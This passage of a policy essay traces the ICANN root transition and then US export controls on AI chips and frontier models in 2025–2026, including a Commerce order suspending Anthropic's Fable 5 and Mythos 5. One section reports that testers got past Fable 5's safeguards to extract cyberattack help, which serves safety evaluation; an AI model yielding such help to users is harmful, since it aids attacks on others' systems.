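Strickling attributed the decision to the 1998 White Paper. "This has been planned since 1998", he told Shankland in *US official*, adding that ICANN had become more accountable and competent since 2009 and that the contract was due to end in 2015. A sixteen-year-old plan cannot explain the timing, particularly as the government had missed its own deadline in 2000 and dropped the goal in 2005. The contract's end date doesn't explain much either, because NTIA could have used its options to extend the contract to 2019. ICANN was probably also less ready than Strickling thought, since its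 community spent two years rewriting its bylaws before the handover.

The plan helps to explain the long delay. Many people did not trust ICANN in its early years. Mueller recounts in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that ICANN put off board elections for three years. When voters then chose several of its critics, the other directors isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. A government that wanted to keep its role could always cite such episodes. The plan also gave the 2014 offer its form, a private body with no government in charge, and let officials present the offer to Congress as a bipartisan promise.

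Pressure from other governments comes closer to fitting the dates. It had failed in 2005, and a 2011 proposal by India, Brazil and South Africa for a UN committee on internet policy also failed. But in December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union held a conference in Dubai to revise its telecommunications treaty. According to Strickling, 89 countries there backed a resolution to expand the agency's authority over internet issues, and the United States was in the minority. Drazek and colleagues write that the countries did not agree to such a resolution. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since 89 governments signed the conference's final documents, which had a non-binding resolution on the internet attached, while the United States and many of its allies refused.

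The split in Dubai threatened the American argument that governments should stay out. It did not threaten the root directly, because a treaty, like the Tunis text, could not amend the VeriSign agreement. Mueller told Hendrix that other delegations kept pointing out that the United States, while making this argument, was the one government with special power over ICANN. He said the Obama administration came to think that the best answer was to give up that power. The April 2014 *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling* (Strickling, 2014) supports his account, since it discusses the split in Dubai under the heading "Why Take this Step Now".

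Six months after Dubai, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how widely the agency spied on internet traffic. The disclosures did not involve ICANN or the root, but they changed the position of the technical bodies, which had been Washington's most useful supporters. In 2005 the Internet Society and ICANN had both argued against giving governments more control. On 7 October 2013 the heads of both met in Uruguay with those of the main standards bodies and the five regional address registries. In their *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013), they expressed strong concern about the surveillance, asked for faster "globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", and called for all governments to take part "on an equal footing", the phrase the Tunis negotiators had agreed on. Mueller (2013), in *The core Internet institutions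 abandon the US Government*, saw this as a break with three decades of American dominance.

Strickling denied that Snowden's disclosures had driven the decision ("No, not really"), but ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, said that they had "stimulated" the deliberations. Strickling's denial is doubtful, as was David Gross's claim in 2005 that the June Principles had nothing to do with the UN talks. NTIA made its announcement five months after Montevideo and a month before NETmundial, a conference on internet governance that Brazil had called in response to the disclosures. An American official would not have wanted to tell Congress that he had acted because of a leaker, and American companies had a similar reason to play down Snowden's influence. In CircleID's *Those Who Don't Remember 2014 Are Doomed to Repeat It* (2016), a US industry coalition rejected the Snowden explanation and pointed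 to Dubai and the UN reviews.

Observers still disagree about whether Dubai or Snowden mattered more. Ermert (2016), in *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut*, treats Snowden as the trigger. Huston (2025), in *Internet Governance*, thinks the leaks had weakened American diplomatic influence so much that Washington no longer wanted the burden of its role. Mueller thinks the pressure began with Dubai and Snowden added to it. His account fits the record best, because officials had a reason to give up the role before June 2013. But fifteen months passed between Dubai and the announcement, and there was little outward sign of a change until the technical bodies had switched sides. Without Snowden, the United States might well have used its option to extend the contract for a few more years.

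The fourth explanation, that officials and companies wanted to be rid of a grievance, explains how the pressure worked. The Commerce Department gained almost nothing from approving root changes, since it never refused any, but its role gave opponents an argument to use at every UN meeting. The Strategist's *Governing the Net* said at the time that by giving up the role, the United States took away the main argument of the governments that wanted more state control. American business had come to the same view. Its lobby had defended the status quo at the summit, but in 2014 AT&T, Google, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce all backed the transfer.

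The strategy seems to have worked. By Strickling's count, almost 30 of the 89 countries that had opposed the United States in Dubai later joined the GAC's consensus to send the transition plan forward. In his testimony, he gave the announcement only part of the credit, as the State Department had also been lobbying developing countries.

### Which side of 2005 won

UN officials welcomed the announcement as a step towards the "multilateral" governance they had long wanted, according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014). The transition was not multilateral, because no group of governments gained authority over the root, and none of the three WGIG models with an intergovernmental council was adopted. The challengers did secure the working group's principle that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, at least in approving changes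 to the root.

The result is closest to the plan of Mueller and colleagues to "de-nationalize" oversight, but it went further, because their plan would have let the Commerce Department keep approving root changes. Of their six conditions, the right of appeal and the clearer rules for decisions came closest to being met. The board did not get equal representation of all groups. ICANN added a commitment to human rights, but in 2022 it had still not finished the framework for interpreting that commitment. Mueller told Ermert that he was "by no means thrilled" with the new ICANN, but preferred it to one under American supervision.

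Their other important condition, a host-country agreement to shield ICANN from inappropriate US policies, was not met. Instead, the new rules tied ICANN more firmly to California, both to reassure Congress and because the Empowered Community's rights rest on California law. ICANN's bylaws place its main office in Los Angeles County, and the board cannot move the office over the community's objection.

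### ICANN under American law

The end of Commerce oversight therefore removed one way of deleting a country's domain but left others. CircleID's *ICANN at 20* (2018) describes the old fear that the United States could lawfully order ICANN to delete the domains of Cuba, Iran or North Korea. Before 2016 an administration could at least have blocked changes through its agreement with VeriSign. It would now need a statute, a sanctions order or a court judgment that binds ICANN or VeriSign as American companies, and they could fight it in court, so Syria is better protected than before, though not completely.

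Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked US courts to let them seize those countries' domains, .ir, .sy and .kp, as government assets. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in August 2016, two months before the handover, because a forced transfer would harm ICANN and others who depended on the domains. The court did not decide whether a country's domain is property.

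Sanctions are a more routine problem. As an American corporation, ICANN may need a Treasury licence to deal with registries in sanctioned countries. Its community discussed licences during the transition, but in 2022 Drazek and colleagues listed the recommendations on jurisdiction among those still unfinished.

State officials have influence too. In 2020, when ICANN was deciding whether to allow the sale of the registry that runs .org, California's attorney general intervened, and ICANN's board blocked the sale. Drazek and colleagues count this as a success for the new accountability rules, since the board also knew that the community could challenge it. Many who depended on .org names had opposed the sale and were relieved. But the case worried some in ICANN's community because it gave lobbyists a reason to take their next dispute to California's state government.

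The clearest test of ICANN's neutrality came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country-code domains. ICANN refused on 2 March, saying its mission did not extend to sanctions "regardless of the provocations". Refusing would have been harder if the Commerce Department had still been approving root changes, because Ukraine could have taken the request to a sympathetic White House. But Ukraine's request had no legal force, and ICANN has not yet had to respond to a legally binding American order.

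That possibility worries more people now than it did in 2016. Huston, writing after the first tariffs of Donald Trump's second term, asked whether a president could force American companies to threaten another country's digital infrastructure as leverage in a trade negotiation. Some governments used the UN's twenty-year review of the summit, in 2025, to propose moving control of internet addresses again. ICANN's head, Kurtis Lindqvist, said in AFP's *'Splinternets' threat to be avoided, says web address controller* (2025) that most countries he had met, including some former sceptics, thought the current model had worked. The review ended that December with ICANN still in charge of the root. Researchers also have a different worry about ICANN's independence. *Who's behind the wheel?* (2026) examines how autonomous ICANN and similar bodies are from the companies with a stake in their rules.

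## US control over AI chips and models, and how other states responded

The US Commerce Department stopped approving root changes in October 2016, but it now has more power over AI than it ever had over domain names. It decides who abroad may buy the most advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 it ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two frontier models. Its authority over the root came from agreements with ICANN and VeriSign, while its power over AI comes from export control law, which requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain technology abroad or making it available to foreign nationals.

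### Where control lies

Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, separate the hardware that AI runs on from the models. A few companies dominate each. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic develop many of the strongest models. These companies also depend on one another, so a government order to one American firm can affect several others. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud computing.

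A government's options depend on where the technology is. Once a chip has reached a foreign data centre, the seller can't easily take it back, so Washington has to act before the sale or threaten to stop the next one. Anthropic keeps its models on computers it controls or rents, and customers only send requests and receive answers, so it can cut off any customer at any time. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once users have downloaded its parameters.

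A hosted model is the closest match to the root, because one American company can make a change that takes effect everywhere. The change also takes effect faster, since Anthropic disabled its two models on the evening the order arrived, while the deletion of .sy would have taken up to two days to reach every resolver.

American control over AI chips extends to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad falls under US export law if its maker used certain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, widened the rule's reach in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

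### Chip controls since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022. The controls, which also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, were aimed mainly at China. BIS revised them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, capped the number of chips some of them could buy, and put controls on the weights (parameters) of certain advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, BIS meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

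The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would drop the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". American industry had protested, as had partner and allied governments. It's hard to give the foreign objections much credit for the retreat, because Nvidia and other American companies wanted the same thing. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left most of it in the regulations for another eighteen months.

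In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips and introduced case-by-case review. The conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

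Policy then tightened again. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they needed licences to supply companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, wherever those companies were located. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the whole history of the controls as progressive expansion "in fits and starts". Foreign buyers can reasonably expect more restrictions over time, but have had little chance of predicting any particular rule.

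These are the rules as of December 2026. "Chinese company" here means one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau. Most of the rules also apply to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An advanced chip goes to a buyer in China | The seller needs a licence; BIS reviews some chips case by case |
| It goes to a Chinese company in another country | The seller needs a licence |
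| It goes to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | The seller needs a licence, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters |
| It goes to a data centre, anywhere, that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | The seller needs a licence |
| A company sends a model's weights abroad | BIS has removed the control category that the diffusion rule created for them |
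| A foreign user sends a request to a model on American servers | No published rule requires a licence, but Commerce demanded one for two models in June 2026 |

### From a rule in Washington to a data centre in Malaysia

Before November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. This was the usual way around the controls. For example, a Malaysian cloud company could own several thousand of these chips and rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer.

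BIS set the limit for such rentals at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The Malaysian company is far above it. BIS counts data centres together if they share resources over a network, so splitting the work between two such sites wouldn't keep the company under the limit. The requirement can apply even though the company isn't American and bought its chips lawfully, because a later change in how it uses them can also trigger it.

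Companies that were already renting to Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those without one must then stop or, in the words of the rule, "face future export restrictions". Commerce has no officials at the data centres and can't shut anything down there. Its threat works because a company in Malaysia will want newer chips, which now need a licence anyway. A data centre in Malaysia owned by a qualifying American company can get them without a licence, provided the exporter reports the sale.

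The rule had effects abroad within weeks. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by early December, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Because the total includes delayed deals, the lasting damage is probably smaller. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, which helps to explain why BIS cited diversion when it added the five countries.

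Delegates from Brazil, one of the five, led the campaign in Tunis against the Commerce Department's approval of changes to .br, and sellers now need the same department's approval to send advanced chips there. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) emphasises the extra scrutiny of third-party data centres. BIS's interim rule is already in force, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the operators may have a case, but suing the agency that licenses their shipments would be risky.

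### Pax Silica

The United States also needs other countries' help to keep this control. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, and China or countries aligned with it hold many of the minerals that the industry needs. On 11 December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, under which Washington and eight other governments promised to cooperate in protecting the most important parts of the technology supply chain, from minerals through chips to AI.

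Sabbah and Uziel, who work for Israel's National Digital Agency, welcome Pax Silica as a restart for global discussions. They think a UN process would be slow and would give too much weight to states that are not democracies, as the American side argued about the root in 2005. But Pax Silica is about supply, and joining it doesn't give a government a vote on American licences. Singapore was among the first partners, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries whose chip purchases need approval.

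In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The number of partners matches Pax Silica's, but it isn't clear that this is the same group.

### The order of 12 June 2026

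In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It shared Mythos only with selected organisations, about 200 by June, to help them find weaknesses in their own systems. The organisations included hospitals, power companies and water suppliers in more than 15 countries, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

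Within days, officials heard that people had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury Secretary by phone that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. Wheatley (2026) reports in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had also extracted malicious answers from the model within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic replied publicly to Sacks and described the affair as a misunderstanding.

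A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

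Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies Lutnick's letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

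The order disrupted companies that had built the models into their work. Legion, a legal software start-up, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, said that chip controls usually set out restrictions in advance so companies can plan for them, whereas Anthropic's customers had almost no notice.

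### Security reasons and Anthropic's objections

US officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's call but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and argued that the law did not require them to.

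In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen this turn up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company thought that no developer could yet make a model impossible to misuse, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with transparent rules and technical evidence.

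Anthropic's argument is stronger on procedure than on risk. Lawmakers from both parties also criticised BIS's procedures, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. The British testers' results suggest that the weaknesses went somewhat further than the case Anthropic described. But the company had claimed only that nobody had found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards, and the British team had reported only progress towards one.

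The order also addressed neither worry well. If people could get past the safeguards, American criminals could do so as easily as foreign ones. A ban on every foreign national, if it was aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence, would mostly affect people with no connection to those services, including the Canadian, French and Japanese organisations that were using Mythos for defence.

### Whether access is an export

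Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

Lawyers saw a problem with the order's scope, because the regulation concerns particular countries but the order covered all foreign nationals except lawful permanent residents of the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

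They also doubted that anyone had exported anything. A person in Paris who uses Fable 5 never receives the model, only its answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. (The November chip rule avoids some of this difficulty, since it attaches the licence to chips that someone ships or transfers.)

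The government's best reply is that access to a model may amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gets much of the model's ability without ever seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical. BIS doesn't treat releasing a program's machine-readable form to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code, and distillation is similarly laborious. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and had not named any such items.

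On this evidence, Commerce probably overreached, at least under its existing rules. The legal question did not affect the outcome in June, because Anthropic complied before a court could consider it and the order lasted only eighteen days.

### Protests at the G7

The leaders of the G7, seven large, rich democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. In 2005 governments had worried about what Washington might do to their domains, but this time it had already cut off their access. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the United States had begun an era of using AI as a weapon against its allies. European politicians described the American power to shut off a model as a "kill switch".

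Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but thought it would be a mistake to accept the situation without finding other suppliers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He pleaded with Trump not to keep the best models for the United States, warned that American AI companies would lose value if their product could be switched off like a light, and promised more money for French AI.

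These leaders wanted access, and none of them asked for a share in the decision. Diplomats told Reuters that some governments had talked with Lutnick at the opening dinner about a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the restricted models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron took the idea up with Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who were both at the summit. Altman asked for an "international forum" to set testing standards and assess risks.

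The leaders agreed on "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and on more contact between their cybersecurity agencies. These commitments are useful, but they gave no member a right to use an American model. The arrangement also leaves out China, as Bitter (2026) points out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*.

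### Clearance, withdrawal and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to a first group of trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos in the spring were not included, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

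Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

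It's unclear why officials were satisfied after eighteen days. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had done to meet the officials' concerns. The talks they describe involved the company and the administration but no foreign government. The allies' protests may have added some pressure, but the shutdown had also taken Fable 5 away from Americans, which probably mattered more in Washington.

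OpenAI, meanwhile, accepted limits without an order. The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June and attributed it to the government's request. Altman said the process wasn't quite what his company thought "optimal".

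The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July. A White House official denied having approved the wider release, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official pointed to an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. The official was right that companies formally needed no permission, but Kessler told Congress the same month that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A company that had seen Anthropic lose two models overnight would have had good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

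### Access since July

The administration continued to shape who gets new models first. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, reports that officials had begun choosing which companies and organisations got early access, a decision developers had previously made themselves. The White House denied approving releases. By September companies were competing to join its trusted partner programme, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that outsiders couldn't tell how it worked. Allied governments raised US control of AI models only informally around NATO's July summit in Ankara, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

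Even Britain's access to new American models came into doubt, although its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It dropped the request about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work.

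The reversal was good news for Britain, but Washington could later undo it. By early December no government had announced an agreement that guaranteed allies access to American frontier models, and Lutnick still had the power to restore the June restrictions.

### The cryptography findings

In December other governments learned that Washington also hears first about what the models discover. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use (SI is their abbreviation for super intelligence). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*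 (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to finish moving to them in the first half of 2027. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe officials and the companies coordinating their messages to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

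Researchers who find a flaw normally report it to whoever can fix it, which here means everyone who uses the affected cryptography, including foreign governments and banks. The companies instead went to the US government, whose NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. There is a good case for telling few people, since a leak would help attackers everywhere and the remedy, switching to the post-quantum standards, is public and open to every country. But because the dates are secret, other states can't tell how long a head start the NSA had. A government that doesn't know the algorithms also can't tell which of its systems are exposed, so it has to replace them without knowing which are the most urgent.

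## The main views on whether the root dispute is a precedent for AI

People who worked on internet governance were comparing it with AI well before the Commerce Department cut off foreign users in June 2026. Most of them ask whether an institution like ICANN or the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) could govern AI. They spend less time on the dispute itself, in which one government held a power that others wanted to share or end. But ICANN could be a poor template for AI even if the dispute over it is a good guide to how states will behave.

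Few people outside the internet field treat the root as an obvious precedent for AI. Researchers who design international bodies for AI usually draw on other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists these, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's aviation agency, its climate science panel and the physics laboratory CERN.

### The case for mixed bodies

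Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) make the fullest recent case for learning from internet governance in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. They published it days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva alongside the annual WSIS follow-up meeting.

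They credit WSIS with bringing companies, engineers and civil society into a UN process, and with linking digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. They contrast this with the first AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, which were small and dominated by rich governments and technology companies. Their best argument is that no single group knows enough to govern AI alone. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) had already made this argument, and added that poorer countries need to be involved from the beginning because gaps are hard to close later.

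Pielemeier and colleagues also praise WSIS for avoiding a treaty and central rule-making. This is the weakest part of their case, because governments at the summit did not agree that central rules were unwise. Several wanted a council and gave up only because they could not force the United States to accept one. The outcome may still have been good, but it is poor evidence that governments will choose similar restraint with AI.

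They acknowledge that the summit's main failing was that years of dialogue produced few concrete results. They want the UN's AI dialogue to produce commitments from governments and companies, and to track whether those commitments are kept.

ICANN itself has fewer defenders as a model. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, uses it as a hopeful example in her book *AI Needs You* (2024), admiring its "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work". In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of her book and two others, Chesterman (2025) replies that ICANN handles an "exceptionally narrow" category of disputes about unique identifiers. AI raises questions about work, weapons, elections and privacy that nobody could settle by keeping an accurate list.

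Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar and trustee of the Internet Society, listed ICANN as a "potential model" for AI in 2024. In March 2026, in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he argued against using internet governance as a template, and he confirmed in a comment that this included ICANN. He thinks ICANN came out of unusually favourable conditions, because the internet was just becoming commercial, the American government wanted to hand over the work, and a group of respected engineers was ready to do it. Domain names must also be unique, so someone has to keep the register and can charge for each name, and those fees pay for ICANN's open meetings.

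AI has no equivalent of the register. Mok writes that people once wanted "one world, one Internet", but that no sane person wants "one AI". Most governments would like more suppliers to choose from. He would keep only the principle of making decisions from the bottom up and sharing power, which he finds missing from AI governance today.

### Mueller's case against state control

Milton Mueller, a long-time critic of American oversight, published his account of the root dispute, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, in May 2025. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* summarises the book's conclusions about AI. Mueller warns against assuming that state control is the best answer to worries about AI, because governments often turn technologies into weapons or tools of surveillance. He thinks ICANN showed that people outside government can run critical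 infrastructure and largely keep it out of geopolitical conflict, citing its refusal to remove Russia's domains. For AI, he suggests looking at industry self-regulation, multistakeholder bodies and new transnational arrangements.

He put the argument more bluntly to Hendrix, saying that AI runs on infrastructure that crosses borders and that territorial states can't easily control it. States could in principle govern it together, but he thinks they are "too militaristic and nationalistic to cooperate". He therefore expects little from the United Nations unless the powerful states decide to use it for a treaty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that private governance organisations work across borders more readily than governments do, although it proposes that the United States build them at home first.

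The June 2026 order came a year after Mueller's book and fits his warning well, but his remedy is harder to apply to AI. ICANN became independent because a government that held the power chose to give it up, and no government is offering to do this for AI. ICANN also kept a list that it had no interest in exploiting, while AI developers own and compete to sell the products that a self-regulating industry would have to restrain. Mok similarly says that AI governance begins with heavy "corporate capture". Chesterman notes that by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index.

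Self-regulation is also easier to defend if the possible harm is modest. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (7 June 2026), Mueller's Internet Governance Project mocked the fear that AI would destroy humanity or eliminate all jobs, and pointed to American unemployment of 4.3%. The figure is a fair reply to claims of mass unemployment, but the post doesn't address the worry behind the Commerce Department's order five days later, that a model could help people break into computers.

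Mueller concedes some of this. He told Hendrix that specialists and businesses end up with the most influence in open processes because taking part takes time and money. He also doubted that purely private institutions could impose hard rules on some activities, and said he did not know where a better balance would come from. His critics make the opposite diagnosis. CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* traces today's problems to 1996, when the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments and Congress shielded internet platforms from liability for what their users posted. On this view, the mistake was to let technology develop faster than the law, and Mueller would repeat it.

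### The case that the settlement was unfair

Sophia Bekele replied to Mok within days. Her company had applied to run .africa and lost after African governments objected through ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she sets out the record of ICANN's independent review process, in which an outside panel decides whether the board followed its bylaws. Companies and others have filed more than a dozen cases since 2012, and she puts the legal fees in the millions of dollars.

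Her complaint is that winning a review changes little. The panel in her case found that the board had broken the bylaws, but a later lawsuit failed before trial because her lawyers had argued during the review that the company could not go to court, and the court held it to that position. Another applicant won a review and $235,000 in fees, yet ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. In the .persiangulf case, the panel did not notice until January 2026 that the claimant company had been legally dissolved in 2018.

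Bekele is an interested party, and both of those panel victories came before the 2016 handover strengthened ICANN's accountability rules, so they are weaker evidence about ICANN today. The .africa case is also ambiguous. She sees the African Union's opposition as a sign that ICANN's procedures turned an African body against an African applicant, but African governments could say that they were using one of the few channels they had. Still, her evidence supports a narrower claim that matters for AI: a body can publish its rules, hold open meetings and offer an appeal, yet give the people it has wronged no useful remedy. She wants an institution that can examine staff misconduct as well as board decisions, with poorer countries as "co-author of the rules".

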